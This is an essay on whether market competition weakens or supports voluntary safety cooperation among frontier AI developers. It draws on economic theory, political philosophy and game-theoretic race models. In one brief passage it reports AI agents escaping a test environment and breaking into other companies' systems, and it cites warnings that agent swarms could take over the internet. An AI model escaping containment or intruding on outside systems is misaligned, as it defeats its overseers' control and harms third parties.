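# Market incentives and voluntary cooperation in governing transformative technology

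## The question and the concepts it depends on

A transformative technology is one that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the example that governments and researchers now discuss most. Such a technology brings dangers that no company or country can remove alone, so people have to exercise restraint together, often before any law requires it. Scholars disagree about whether markets weaken or strengthen this cooperation. Some think competition for profit wears down the trust and sense of duty on which voluntary restraint depends. Others think trade teaches strangers to deal fairly, and that firms have good reason to honour their word because they want to keep their customers. For AI, the answer affects how much companies can do to reduce the dangers themselves and how much falls to the state.

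AI is an awkward case because some of the people who warn of its dangers are also building it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are frontier developers, which are companies that build the most capable models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents, programs that pursue tasks without step-by-step instructions, could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He wrote that commercial incentives can make such risks worse. According to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, a senior Anthropic scientist put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and an OpenAI safety researcher put the risk at 70%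 without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

These are personal guesses, but one would expect people who hold them to go slowly. Yet both companies had released new flagship models earlier that month. According to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, none of the companies backing Amodei's plan had publicly named a model it would delay. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that both companies were also heading for what could be record share sales, though OpenAI had put its own off for the year.

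US Vice President JD Vance said that companies that think they are building Frankenstein should stop. Many people inside the companies think they have less freedom to stop than Vance suggests. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a statement on "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development (reprinted in full in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signers made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by one rough count, and included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's own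 company is winning that race and doubts that the industry should police itself.

### Four concepts from economics

The signers described a collective action problem, in which each party gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. For example, the first spectator to stand up at a match sees better, but once everyone is standing, nobody sees better than before and everyone has the discomfort of standing. The legal researcher Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, takes the term from a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, who applied it to AI companies that cut corners on safety for fear of falling behind.

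Suppose each of five firms can spend $10 million on safety research and publish the results, and each project is worth $4 million to every firm, including the one that paid for it. A firm that pays alone loses $6 million. If all five pay, each gets $20 million in value and comes out $10 million ahead. But a firm that doesn't pay while the other four do comes out $16 million ahead. So each firm has reason to rely on the others' research without paying for its own, which economists call free riding, and if they all do, the research never happens. In general, if a contribution costs *c* and is worth *b* to each of *n* parties, the problem arises when *b* < *c* < *nb*.

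The trap depends on those numbers. If one firm is so large that its own project is worth $12 million to it, that firm will pay regardless of what the others do. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors in this position, and suggest that great powers might fill this role for AI safety.

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who did not choose it. When someone heats their house with a wood stove, for example, the whole street gets the smoke. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI system that lets people produce sexual images of others without their consent. The victims bear costs that the developer does not, so the developer has too little reason to prevent them.

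Externalities limit what cooperation among firms can achieve, which discussions of AI races often overlook. If each project in the five-firm example were worth only $1 million to each firm but $100 million to the public, the firms would together get back $5 for every $10 they spent, even if they trusted each other completely. The research would not happen, even though the firms had no collective action problem among themselves. A pact between rivals removes the penalty for being careful, but it does not make them count other people's losses as their own. Firms have more reason to prevent a disaster that would also hurt them and their owners, which may be why executives talk about cooperation most readily when they talk about catastrophe.

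A public good is something nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use does not diminish. A street lamp, for example, lights the way for everyone who passes, whether or not they paid for it. Blomquist and colleagues list a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as global public goods. They argue that AI safety resembles these because the whole world benefits from the lower risk, while the company that takes the precautions pays their full cost. This is true of some safety work but less true of the rest. A company whose model lies to users or deletes their files loses customers, so it has a selfish reason to fix the model. The blogger thezvi thinks the big AI companies invest far too little in safety even by the standard of their own interests, and that investing more would increase their sales. If so, part of the shortfall is an ordinary business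 mistake, and competition ought to correct it.

A commons is a shared resource that is hard to fence off and, unlike a public good, can be used up. In a lake where any villager may fish, each extra catch feeds one family and leaves fewer fish for the others, and a family that holds back mostly leaves more for its neighbours to take. AI fits this concept less well, since one company's knowledge does not shrink when another company learns the same thing. The nearest match is perhaps public trust, which one company's accident can use up for the whole industry. The commons matters here mainly because people who share one face the same temptation as competitors in a race, and because researchers have watched real villages deal with that temptation over many years.

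### What counts as spontaneous cooperation

Spontaneous cooperation is restraint or joint action that people or firms agree on among themselves, without being ordered to by a state. It includes unwritten norms, joint pauses, public promises that a firm makes in the hope that others will match them, and industry self-regulation, where competing firms set safety rules and apply them to themselves. Felstead's list for AI companies includes testing each other's models, reporting accidents to each other, pooling computing power for safety work, and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. Some of this cooperation already takes place through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI when Felstead wrote.

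Voluntary cooperation excludes statutes, court orders and regulators' instructions, even when firms welcome them. According to Legal 500's Spanish-language column *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), President Trump signed a voluntary self-regulation agreement with the leading AI companies on 29 September 2026. This case is borderline because no law compelled the companies to sign, but it is hard for a firm to refuse a president's invitation.

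Cartels that raise prices are also excluded, but they are harder to separate because a cartel, like a safety pact, is a voluntary agreement between rivals to hold back. Members of a cartel hold back to charge their customers more, whereas members of a safety pact give something up to spare other people a harm. One agreement can do both, and people argue about which effect is larger. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, concedes that Amodei may mean well, but argues that heavy safety rules would crush newcomers and leave the market to Anthropic and the other established companies. Settling such disputes requires looking beyond an agreement's stated purpose to its effects on prices, new entrants and the danger itself.

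### Markets coordinate people too

Markets are themselves a way of coordinating, so the question is not simply one of markets against coordination. When a harvest fails, the price of wheat rises, and millions of bakers and shoppers who have never met use less of it. Rival manufacturers agree on the shape of a plug because none of them could sell much otherwise. Restaurants have a reason to serve safe food because poisoning one customer drives others away. Until 2024, the two US agencies that enforce competition law officially held that competition itself pushes firms to work together, for instance to share the cost of expensive research (quoted in Felstead). Amodei hopes for something similar with AI safety. He writes that Anthropic set out to make companies compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

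However, prices and reputation work poorly for harms similar to the dangers at issue. A price reflects what buyers and sellers care about, so it leaves out harm to third parties. Reputation works when people can see who did what, as when diners know which restaurant served them. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers know which safety problems came up in development while outsiders often do not, and that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The useful question about any particular market is therefore whether it rewards, ignores or punishes a given kind of restraint. The answer can differ between two kinds of restraint in the same industry.

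### Three ways markets might erode cooperation

People who say that markets destroy cooperation may mean quite different things.

One possibility is that people's motives change, so that they care less about others or about shared duties. For example, a researcher might join an AI company to make the technology safe but, after several years of bonuses tied to product launches, worry mostly about launch dates. Some economists have found in experiments that a payment or a fine can reduce the effort people used to give freely, which is called crowding out. They have also found the opposite effect, called crowding in.

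Under competitive pressure, a party that holds back loses ground to its rivals, whatever it cares about. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a company that delays a model for extra tests and loses market share to a less cautious competitor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. It is an open question whether the labs are instead in a stag hunt, a related game in which each side does better by cooperating as long as the other cooperates too, and trust may be enough to secure cooperation.

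Legal barriers are the remaining possibility. Competition laws forbid or discourage agreements between rivals, including agreements that might make the public safer. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a US federal court, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to the companies slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Felstead adds that even a groundless fear of such cases may keep firms from cooperating.

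Competitive pressure and the profit motive are independent mechanisms. Suppose the leaders of a frontier developer care only about humanity's safety and want six more months to test a new model, but a careless rival will not wait. If they delay, customers, investors and engineers move to the rival, which soon has the most powerful model in the world. The leaders may well decide that racing is the responsible choice. Amodei makes an argument of this kind when he writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or simply leave it to authoritarian powers. This reasoning does not depend on greed, but a greedy executive would say the same thing, so an outsider cannot tell from a company's statements whether competitive pressure or the profit motive is driving its decisions.

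Companies can sometimes pause despite this pressure. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its own model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into at least two other companies' systems. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to TechRadar, and neither company collapsed. Vance's "stop" is therefore a fair challenge to anyone who says firms have no choice, though a few weeks' pause is a much smaller sacrifice than the year or two Amodei would like to gain.

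The independence also holds in the other direction. A monopolist's managers may have stopped caring about anything but profit even though they have no rival to fear. Two well-meaning firms might each be willing to keep an agreement with the other but not make one because their lawyers advise against it. The mechanisms can also combine. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit would leave every firm free to slow down alone, but competition puts a firm that does so at a disadvantage. Over the years, competitive pressure may change motives indirectly, if firms that hold back shrink and the least scrupulous people rise.

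The distinction affects which remedies would work. Amodei wants the US government to let rivals talk to each other, which would remove a legal barrier but would not help a firm whose staff no longer care. Changing pay or ownership might restore the staff's concern without changing the race.

### What evidence bears on each

The arguments of political theorists and economists come first because they establish what each side predicts. Researchers can study competitive pressure partly through logic, by giving imaginary firms any goals, even selfless ones, and working out when they would still race. Such models cannot show that markets change motives, because the modeller chooses the motives. To test that, researchers can run experiments in which they add a payment, a fine or a chance to trade and observe what people do. But experiments are short, and people's values may take generations to change,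 so it also helps to compare whole societies that differ in how much they trade with strangers. These comparisons cover the long run, but societies with more trade also tend to differ in religion, schooling and government, which makes the effect of trade hard to isolate.

In fishing villages and forest communities, people had real stakes over many years, but their motives are hard to separate from the pressure they were under. Industries that restrained themselves are more like AI because their members were commercial rivals. The AI companies' own record is the closest comparison, but it is also the shortest, covers a handful of firms, and depends heavily on what those firms choose to disclose.

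Studying legal barriers means reading statutes, regulators' guidance and court files to establish whether the law blocks safety agreements or companies merely fear that it does. According to the Legal 500 column, the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety testing lawful and a pact to slow innovation close to the core of what competition law prohibits. A court may eventually have to decide what the law allows. The September lawsuit was still at an early stage in mid-November 2026, when *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that a judge had just refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case.

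## Arguments from political theory and economics

The usual view in eighteenth-century Europe was that commerce made people gentler and more honest. Many nineteenth-century writers thought instead that it dissolved the loyalties that hold a community together. *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (Hirschman, 1982) found that the two camps had almost never answered each other, although each relied on assumptions that the other would have disputed.

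### Commerce and good conduct

Montesquieu, a French political philosopher, wrote in 1748 that "wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle", and he thought that trade was mainly the cause of gentle manners rather than their result. Hirschman notes that writers of the period rarely explained how trade had this effect. The fullest account he found was in a book on commerce by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704. Ricard thought that merchants learn to be honest and prudent because they need these qualities to succeed, and that they avoid scandal because it would damage their credit. He allowed that some of this good conduct might be for show.

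Adam Smith argued in his lectures on law in the 1760s that merchants keep their word because they make contracts so often. Ambassadors negotiate so seldom that one of them may gain more from a single trick than he loses in reputation. But a merchant who makes twenty contracts a day would lose far more from a reputation for cheating than he could gain on any one of them. Smith thought this was why the Dutch, the most commercial people in Europe, were also the most faithful to their word.

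Smith's merchant is more honest than his ambassador only because he has more to lose. In Ricard's account, the merchant's honesty seems to become a habit. A merchant with honest habits would hand in a stranger's lost purse even when nobody was watching, while one who only feared for his reputation might keep it. Smith's explanation also applies only when the cheat wants to keep the victim's business. A mill owner who never short-changes a buyer may still pollute the river, because the villagers downstream buy nothing from him.

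Georg Simmel, an early twentieth-century German sociologist, added that competition itself creates ties, since sellers must study what customers want to win them from rivals. Hirschman points out that these ties are between sellers and customers, not between competitors. A safety pact among AI companies needs trust between competitors. So even if Montesquieu, Smith and Simmel were correct, their arguments would give little reason to expect such a pact, except perhaps where rivals are also each other's customers, as when one AI company rents computing power from another.

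### Polanyi and Hirsch on what markets use up

*The Great Transformation* (Polanyi, 1944) is the best-known statement of the opposite view. Drawing on anthropology, Polanyi argued that in most societies people have produced and shared goods mainly to keep their standing with others. On the Trobriand Islands in the western Pacific, for example, a man gave the best of his crop to his sister's family and got little in return except a good name, which he lost if he was slack. Polanyi thought that nobody in such communities went hungry unless everybody did.

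In Polanyi's view, factories changed this because the owners of expensive machines needed a steady supply of labour, land and money, and in a commercial society they could get it only by buying all three. He called labour and land fictitious commodities because labour is people living their lives, land is nature, and nobody makes either in order to sell it. For wages alone to decide where people worked and how they lived, employers and governments had to remove every other claim on them, including those of kinship, neighbourhood, profession and creed. He thought a society that did this completely would destroy itself.

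Polanyi's starkest example is India under British rule. Villages had once kept small stores of grain against a bad harvest, but by the late nineteenth century these were gone and the grain went into one large market. When crops failed, the railways could bring food in, but prices rose beyond what hungry villagers could pay. Polanyi's claim is that the villagers no longer had a common store to share, which differs from the claim that trade makes people greedy. They may have cared about each other as much as ever.

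Polanyi's prediction of collapse is hard to test because he argued that the industrial countries survived only because people there protected themselves in time. He wrote that powerful protective reactions to the new English labour market began almost instantly. Parliament limited working hours in 1847, and hundreds of thousands of workers joined the reformer Robert Owen's movement, which founded cooperative shops and helped to start the trade unions. Polanyi thought that this movement failed and that landowners in Parliament did most of the protecting. Still, the market's effects drove those workers to cooperate voluntarily. Polanyi's colonial cases, where people had no such protection, fit his theory better, but conquest and foreign rule also damaged those societies.

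In *The Muddled Mystique of Karl Polanyi*, the economist Hodgson (2016) also finds Polanyi's book inconsistent, because it treats the market as self-regulating while showing that officials had to create and supervise it. Hodgson adds that Polanyi underestimated how far wage labour had already developed in England, and that Trobriand-style reciprocity works among hundreds of people who meet face to face but not among millions. If village life survived the earlier growth of wage labour, markets were less corrosive than Polanyi thought.

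The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which Hirschman summarises, that markets need people to be truthful, trust each other, show restraint and honour obligations. He thought people inherited these virtues from religion and older ways of life, and that the self-interested habits of market society wear them away without replacing them. Restraint therefore declines just as a more complex economy needs more of it. Hirsch extended the argument to governments, whose officials must care about the general interest to manage an economy, but a system that runs on self-interest does not produce such people. If he is right, handing a problem such as AI safety to the state does not solve it, because regulators' public spirit is declining too.

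Hirschman suggests why Hirsch's idea appealed to people in the 1970s. Game theorists had shown that pure self-interest leads to poor results in a prisoner's dilemma, yet market societies had not collapsed. This made it easy to infer that people were following cooperative norms older than the market. But they might have learned those norms by trading, as Ricard believed. To make his case, Hirsch would have to show that little or nothing in a market society renews the virtues it uses.

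### Whether a price changes the thing for sale

Other critics of markets make a narrower claim about what happens when something people used to give is sold instead. The British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared blood donation in Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many people sold their blood. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970) he argued that paying for blood made it worse, because people who need the money have a reason to hide an illness. He also argued that payment displaced giving. The economist Kenneth Arrow replied in 1972 that a market adds a choice without removing any, so anyone who wants to give blood can still do so.

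Arrow's reply is correct if donors care only about the patient who receives the blood. However, once blood sells for $50, donating it amounts to giving away $50 rather than something priceless, and some people may find that less worthwhile. Which kind of donor is more common is an empirical question, and researchers have since tested Titmuss's claim in experiments.

The philosopher Michael Sandel generalised the point in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), which separates two complaints about markets. One is that they are unfair, since poor people may sell things only because they are desperate. The other is that a price can corrupt a good by encouraging people to value it in the wrong way. A school that pays children to read may get more reading this year but produce adults who think of reading as a chore. The complaint about corruption would apply even if everyone had the same income.

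Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue in *Markets Without Limits* (2016) that if people may do something for free, they may do it for money. In their view, the meaning of a payment is a convention that differs between cultures and can change. Cash is a rude wedding present in some places and the normal one in others. They also argue that a market's effects depend on its design, including the price, the form of payment and who may take part. For example, someone who would find cash for a kidney degrading might accept a tax credit.

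This is a good answer to the claim that selling a certain thing is always wrong, but it is less helpful to an official whose citizens will take a payment as an insult, whether or not they could learn to see it differently. Sandel's worry could apply to AI if, for example, a government let companies pay a fee to skip a safety test, because the companies might then come to treat a duty as an ordinary business expense.

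### What a market can do without good intentions

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist, defended markets without claiming that they make anyone a better person. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he described how a shortage of tin raises its price, which leads people to use less of it without needing to know why the price rose. Nobody designed this system, and no planner could collect all the facts that people use in it.

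Polanyi's account of the Indian famines shows the harm the same process can do. A rising price persuades people to use less grain, but it cuts consumption most among people with little money, whatever their need. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek conceded that prices also fail to deal with harm to outsiders, such as factory smoke or the harmful effects of deforestation, and that society must find some substitute for prices in those cases. His defence therefore covers the danger from AI only where developers themselves would pay for the damage.

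In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argued that a perfectly competitive market has no need for morality, which he understood as limits on self-interest that leave everyone better off if everyone accepts them. In such a market, no trader can influence prices, every good is private and no transaction affects outsiders. Economists had already proved that when everyone in this kind of market pursues their own interest, nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. No agreement to limit their self-interest could therefore benefit everybody, so Gauthier called the market a morally free zone.

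When there are externalities, self-interest can leave everyone worse off than they need to be. Suppose the dye from a cloth mill costs the fishermen downstream £30 a week. A filter would cost £15 a week and stop the damage, but the mill has no reason of its own to buy one. If the fishermen paid the mill £20 a week to run the filter, they would be £10 better off and the mill £5 better off, but each side has to trust the other to keep the agreement. Gauthier argued that it is rational to be a person who keeps such agreements, provided people can tell fairly well who else will keep them. Most of the dangers of AI are externalities, so they fall in the part of economic life where he thought self-interest needs limits.

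Hirschman also noted that buyers and sellers in the textbook market are anonymous and never need to meet again, so they form no ties. An economist who defends markets as perfectly competitive therefore cannot also claim that they build trust. Real markets, with repeated bargaining and few firms, do let people get to know each other. But Smith thought that rival suppliers who get to know each other are likely to conspire against the public, which is the suspicion behind competition law.

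Some defenders of markets claim more than Hayek or Gauthier did. In *Reclaiming Virtue Ethics for Economics*, Bruni and Sugden (2013) answer critics who draw on virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. These critics argue that people in markets act only for outside rewards such as money and so neglect the value of the work itself. Bruni and Sugden reply that the purpose of a market is cooperation for mutual benefit, and that traits which serve this purpose, such as trustworthiness and respect for what other people want, are virtues. On this view, a good trader intends the deal to help both sides, so trade is a form of mutual assistance.

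This describes an admirable trader but doesn't show how common such traders are. A seller who exploits buyers' ignorance may well grow faster than one who doesn't. The benefit also extends only to the people making the deal, so the mill and its cloth buyers can treat each other fairly while the fishermen lose their catch. Bruni and Sugden count accepting competition as a market virtue, so a company that asked its rivals to slow down with it would have to justify that on other grounds.

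### Group size, trust and the state

Mancur Olson thought that groups fail to cooperate for reasons that have little to do with commerce. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that self-interested people will not act for their common interest unless the group is quite small or something such as coercion makes them do it. In a "privileged" group, one member's share of the value exceeds the whole cost, so that member has reason to act alone. In the example of five AI firms, a firm would have needed more than half of the value to have that reason, and each got a fifth. In a large group the shares are usually tiny, and nobody notices who has stopped contributing.

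A trade union of a million members has a collective action problem whether or not its members have market values, while a club of four may avoid one even if they are all greedy. Olson also pointed out that competing firms face a collective action problem over prices. All of them want a high price, but each sells more until the price falls, which benefits customers. The small number of frontier developers should make it easier for them to cooperate on safety, but also on prices.

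Many readers took Olson's argument as a reason for the state to step in. The political theorist Michael Taylor objected in *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976), later revised as *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987). He showed that people who interact repeatedly can sustain cooperation without a state if each cooperates only when the others do and they care enough about the future. In the five-firm example, a firm gains $10 million in every round in which all five pay. If it cheats, it gains $16 million in one round and nothing after that, because the others stop paying. Cooperating is worth more as long as the firm values each round at more than 37.5% of the one before. A firm that expected to win the AI race outright in the current round might value the next one much less.

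Taylor then argued that when a government provides what neighbours used to provide for each other, they get less practice cooperating and have less reason to know each other, so they need the government more. He compared the state to an addictive drug. Hirsch made the same argument about the market. Taylor's version is hard to test because there are few places without a state to compare.

In *Crowding out Citizenship*, the political scientist Ostrom (2000) made a similar case with more evidence. She rejected both Olson's conclusion, as too general, and the older belief that groups will organise whenever it is in their joint interest. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as enough others do. For conditional cooperators, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, where cooperation can last once it is established. They end up richer than selfish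 people if they can recognise each other and choose their partners, but poorer if they can't tell who is who. So Ostrom thought that rules that help people learn about each other's conduct matter at least as much as rules that change the payoffs.

Ostrom argued that governments which assume everyone is selfish do damage by telling citizens that nobody expects them to act for the common good and that only experts can design rules. In many developing countries, the state took over forests and waters that villagers had managed for centuries. The new agencies were often too weak or corrupt to watch over them, so anybody could plunder resources that had in practice belonged to a village. Her own field studies of such resources supplied much of the evidence.

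She favoured many overlapping authorities, some local and some national, because small communities, she wrote, can become small tyrannies. She also thought a government could strengthen goodwill, since citizens are more willing to pay taxes when they think the system is fair and trust that others are paying. She cites the economists Bruno Frey and Reto Jegen, who concluded that outside intervention weakens people's own motivation when they experience it as control and strengthens it when they experience it as support. If so, whether an intervention leaves people feeling in charge may matter more than whether it comes from a market or a government.

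### Incentives and motives together

*Machiavelli's Mistake*, a 2014 book draft by the economist Bowles, starts from Niccolò Machiavelli's advice that lawmakers must assume all people are wicked. Many economists have followed this advice as a precaution, without believing that everybody is selfish. Bowles argues that policies designed for selfish people can make people more selfish. This could damage markets as well, because banks need borrowers who report their debts truthfully, and employers need people who work hard when nobody is looking.

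One of his examples is the Boston fire department. In December 2001 the commissioner, who had noticed that firefighters tended to call in sick on Mondays and Fridays, replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick that Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and the number of sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431 in a year. The example covers one department, with no comparison group, and anger at the commissioner would explain the increase as well as any lasting change in values.

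Bowles admits that a larger penalty would probably have worked on sick days, but he doubts that it could have secured bravery or professional judgement, which a commissioner cannot measure. A fine affects behaviour directly and also indirectly, by changing people's motives. If each extra dollar adds five minutes of work directly but loses eight minutes by reducing goodwill, the fine backfires. AI regulators might have the same difficulty, since they can count the safety tests a company runs but cannot easily see whether an engineer raises a concern that no test covers.

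Sandel's remedy is to keep markets out of some parts of life. Bowles thinks incentives and markets may not be entirely to blame, because the harm may come from what people think a payment implies about them, such as that their employer doesn't trust them. If so, policymakers can look for incentives that support people's sense of duty. He offers this as a possibility to investigate, and evidence of how often it can be done has to come from the experiments.

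### How opposed views can both be true

Hirschman thought that each of these views of markets might have its "hour of truth" or its "country of truth". Writers praised the gentleness of commerce while trade was expanding in the eighteenth century, and largely stopped during the Industrial Revolution, when factories put craftsmen out of work. The idea that capitalism destroys its own moral basis flourished in the 1930s and 1940s, faded during the long post-war boom and returned in the troubled 1970s. This may be because markets have different effects in different conditions, or because people think better of markets when they are getting richer.

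Hirschman also argued that both effects can occur in the same place at the same time. People who trade every day come to trust each other, but they also learn to calculate in parts of life where they used not to. A society's moral basis would then be eroding and renewing itself at once, and the outcome would depend on which effect is larger. Hirschman saw that the conditions that tip the balance still had to be specified, but he did not specify them himself, so his view is compatible with any result. *Moral Views of Market Society*, a review of later research by the sociologists Fourcade and Healy, found that the rival views had survived both as theories and as moral arguments.

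### Predictions that separate the positions

These positions differ on some points that researchers can observe. If trade makes people honest by habit, people from trading societies should treat strangers fairly even when no one else will find out and they will never meet again. If Smith is right about reputation, they should be fair mainly when others can find out. Hirsch's theory implies that they should be less fair than people who trade little, and that the gap should widen the longer a society has relied on markets.

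Arrow's reasoning implies that offering money for something people give freely should never reduce the amount they supply. Titmuss and Sandel expect that it sometimes will, and if the payment has changed what the act means, supply may stay low after the payment stops. Bowles, like Brennan and Jaworski, would expect the same payment to have different effects depending on how people understand it.

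If Olson is right, cooperation should depend mostly on how many members a group has and how much each stands to gain. Ostrom, by contrast, would expect groups whose members can watch each other and make their own rules to do much better than groups of the same size that cannot. Taylor's theory implies that a community will cooperate less after the state takes over a shared task, and that cooperation will not quickly recover if the state withdraws.

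For companies, the important question is whether the profit motive has made managers indifferent to safety or competitive pressure leads them to neglect it. If the profit motive is the cause, a firm with a long lead over its rivals should be no more careful than the rest. If competitive pressure is the cause, that firm should be more careful, and it should start to cut corners as its rivals catch up.

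## Formal models of competing AI developers, and a test with human players

Suppose two firms are developing the same AI system, and each must choose between being careful and being fast. The winner earns a prize of 100. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a firm that is fast while its rival is careful wins 80% of the time. The risk of a disaster is zero if both firms are careful, 10% if one is fast and 15% if both are. If a disaster happens, each firm loses an amount *D*, whichever of them caused it.

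A firm's payoff is its chance of winning the prize times 100, minus the risk of a disaster times *D*. If *D* is 200, two careful firms expect 50 each. A lone fast firm expects 80 − 20 = 60, and its careful rival expects 20 − 20 = 0. Two fast firms expect 50 − 30 = 20 each. Whatever the rival does, a firm does better by being fast, since 60 is more than 50 and 20 is more than 0. Both firms therefore end up with 20 when they could have had 50, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma, though a large enough *D* would change the game.

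| Cost of a disaster to each firm | Both careful | Fast against a careful rival | Careful against a fast rival | Both fast | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 400 | 50 | 40 | −20 | −10 | Stag hunt |
| 800 | 50 | 0 | −60 | −70 | Care is always best |

At 400, a firm does better being careful if its rival is careful (50 against 40) and fast if its rival is fast (−10 against −20). If both are careful or both are fast, neither gains by switching alone, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. At 800, a firm does better being careful even if its rival is fast.

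The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at *D* = 300, and to a game where care is always best at *D* = 600. Speeding up always adds 30 points to a firm's chance of winning, which is worth 30. Against a careful rival it also adds 10 points of risk, and the expected loss from that exceeds 30 once *D* is above 300. Against a fast rival it adds only 5 points of risk, so the expected loss exceeds 30 only once *D* is above 600. The stag hunt exists because the second firm to speed up adds less risk than the first. If each added 10 points, the game would change at 300 directly from a prisoner's dilemma to one where care is always best.

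*D* is only the part of the harm that falls on the firm. Suppose a disaster does 4,000 of harm worldwide. With the same technology and the same danger, a firm that bears 5% of that harm is in a prisoner's dilemma, one that bears 10% is in a stag hunt, and one that bears 20% is careful without any agreement. Liability law could therefore change which game the firms are in by making them pay for more of the harm they do.

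So far, the loser of the race has only missed out on the prize. If it also loses 100, perhaps because its customers and engineers leave, the boundaries rise to 600 and 1,200. A firm for which a disaster costs 400 is then back in a prisoner's dilemma. In general, a loss of *L* raises the boundaries to 300 + 3*L* and 600 + 6*L*.

This also shows how a selfless firm might race. If it counted the full harm of 4,000 as its own and didn't mind losing, it would always be careful. But it might think its rival's victory would do 600 of harm, because the rival is reckless or serves a dictator. Against a fast rival, it would then expect −860 from care and −850 from speed, so it would speed up too. It would still be careful if it trusted the rival to be careful, which makes its situation a stag hunt. Amodei's argument that holding back would leave AI to authoritarian powers has this form.

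### How much trust a careful firm needs

In a stag hunt, a firm is willing to be careful only if it is confident enough that its rival will be careful too. When a disaster costs 400 and losing costs nothing extra, a firm that puts the chance of a careful rival at *p* expects 50*p* − 20(1 − *p*) from care and 40*p* − 10(1 − *p*) from speed. Care is better if *p* is above one half.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) used a calculation of this kind in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, when all three worked at OpenAI. They listed five factors that make a firm more willing to cooperate, and each corresponds to a number in the calculation. "High trust" is a larger *p*. "Shared upside" is a reward above 50 when both firms are careful. "Low exposure" means that a careful firm loses less than 20 when its rival cheats. "Low advantage" means that a firm gains less than 40 by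 cheating, and "shared downside" means that two fast firms do worse than −10.

If a lone fast firm won 75% of the time instead of 80%, a firm would need only 25% confidence in its rival, and at 70% any confidence at all would be enough. Askell and colleagues pointed out that being first may not be worth much, because later firms can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. They wrote about what would happen if being first brought at least a moderate advantage, but did not predict that it would.

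They also asked why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, since those companies want to reach the market quickly too. They thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of failures, which would mean a larger *D* in the example.

Askell and colleagues assumed that firms care only about profit to study the worst case, although they found this assumption implausible. They warned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling, much as Ostrom warned about governments that assume everyone is selfish. In the example, a firm that comes to believe its rival cares only about profit will lower its estimate of *p* and may then go fast, which gives the rival reason to do the same.

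### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who think countries or companies have to race often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents their case this way before rejecting it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that could match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. The paper argues that racing increases several risks, may bring smaller benefits than people think, and makes opponents more likely to race.

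The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a more exact objection. In its model, each of two sides either builds a superintelligent AI or pauses. If both pause, nothing happens. If one builds, it either wins or loses control of its AI, which ruins both sides. Building against a rival that has paused is worthwhile only if the chance of winning times the value of winning exceeds the chance of ruin times the harm of ruin. If ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, building is not worthwhile when the chance of ruin is above 10%. Above that point the game is a stag hunt, and a pause can last without punishment if each side can verify that the other has paused.

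The worked example supports the post's main point, since a higher cost or risk of disaster also turns its prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The post also concludes that fear of losing cannot turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. This holds in the post's model because nobody loses when both sides pause. But in the worked example, two careful firms are still racing and one will lose, so a greater fear of losing makes cheating more tempting. A complete pause may therefore be easier to sustain than a careful race, if the parties can agree to one.

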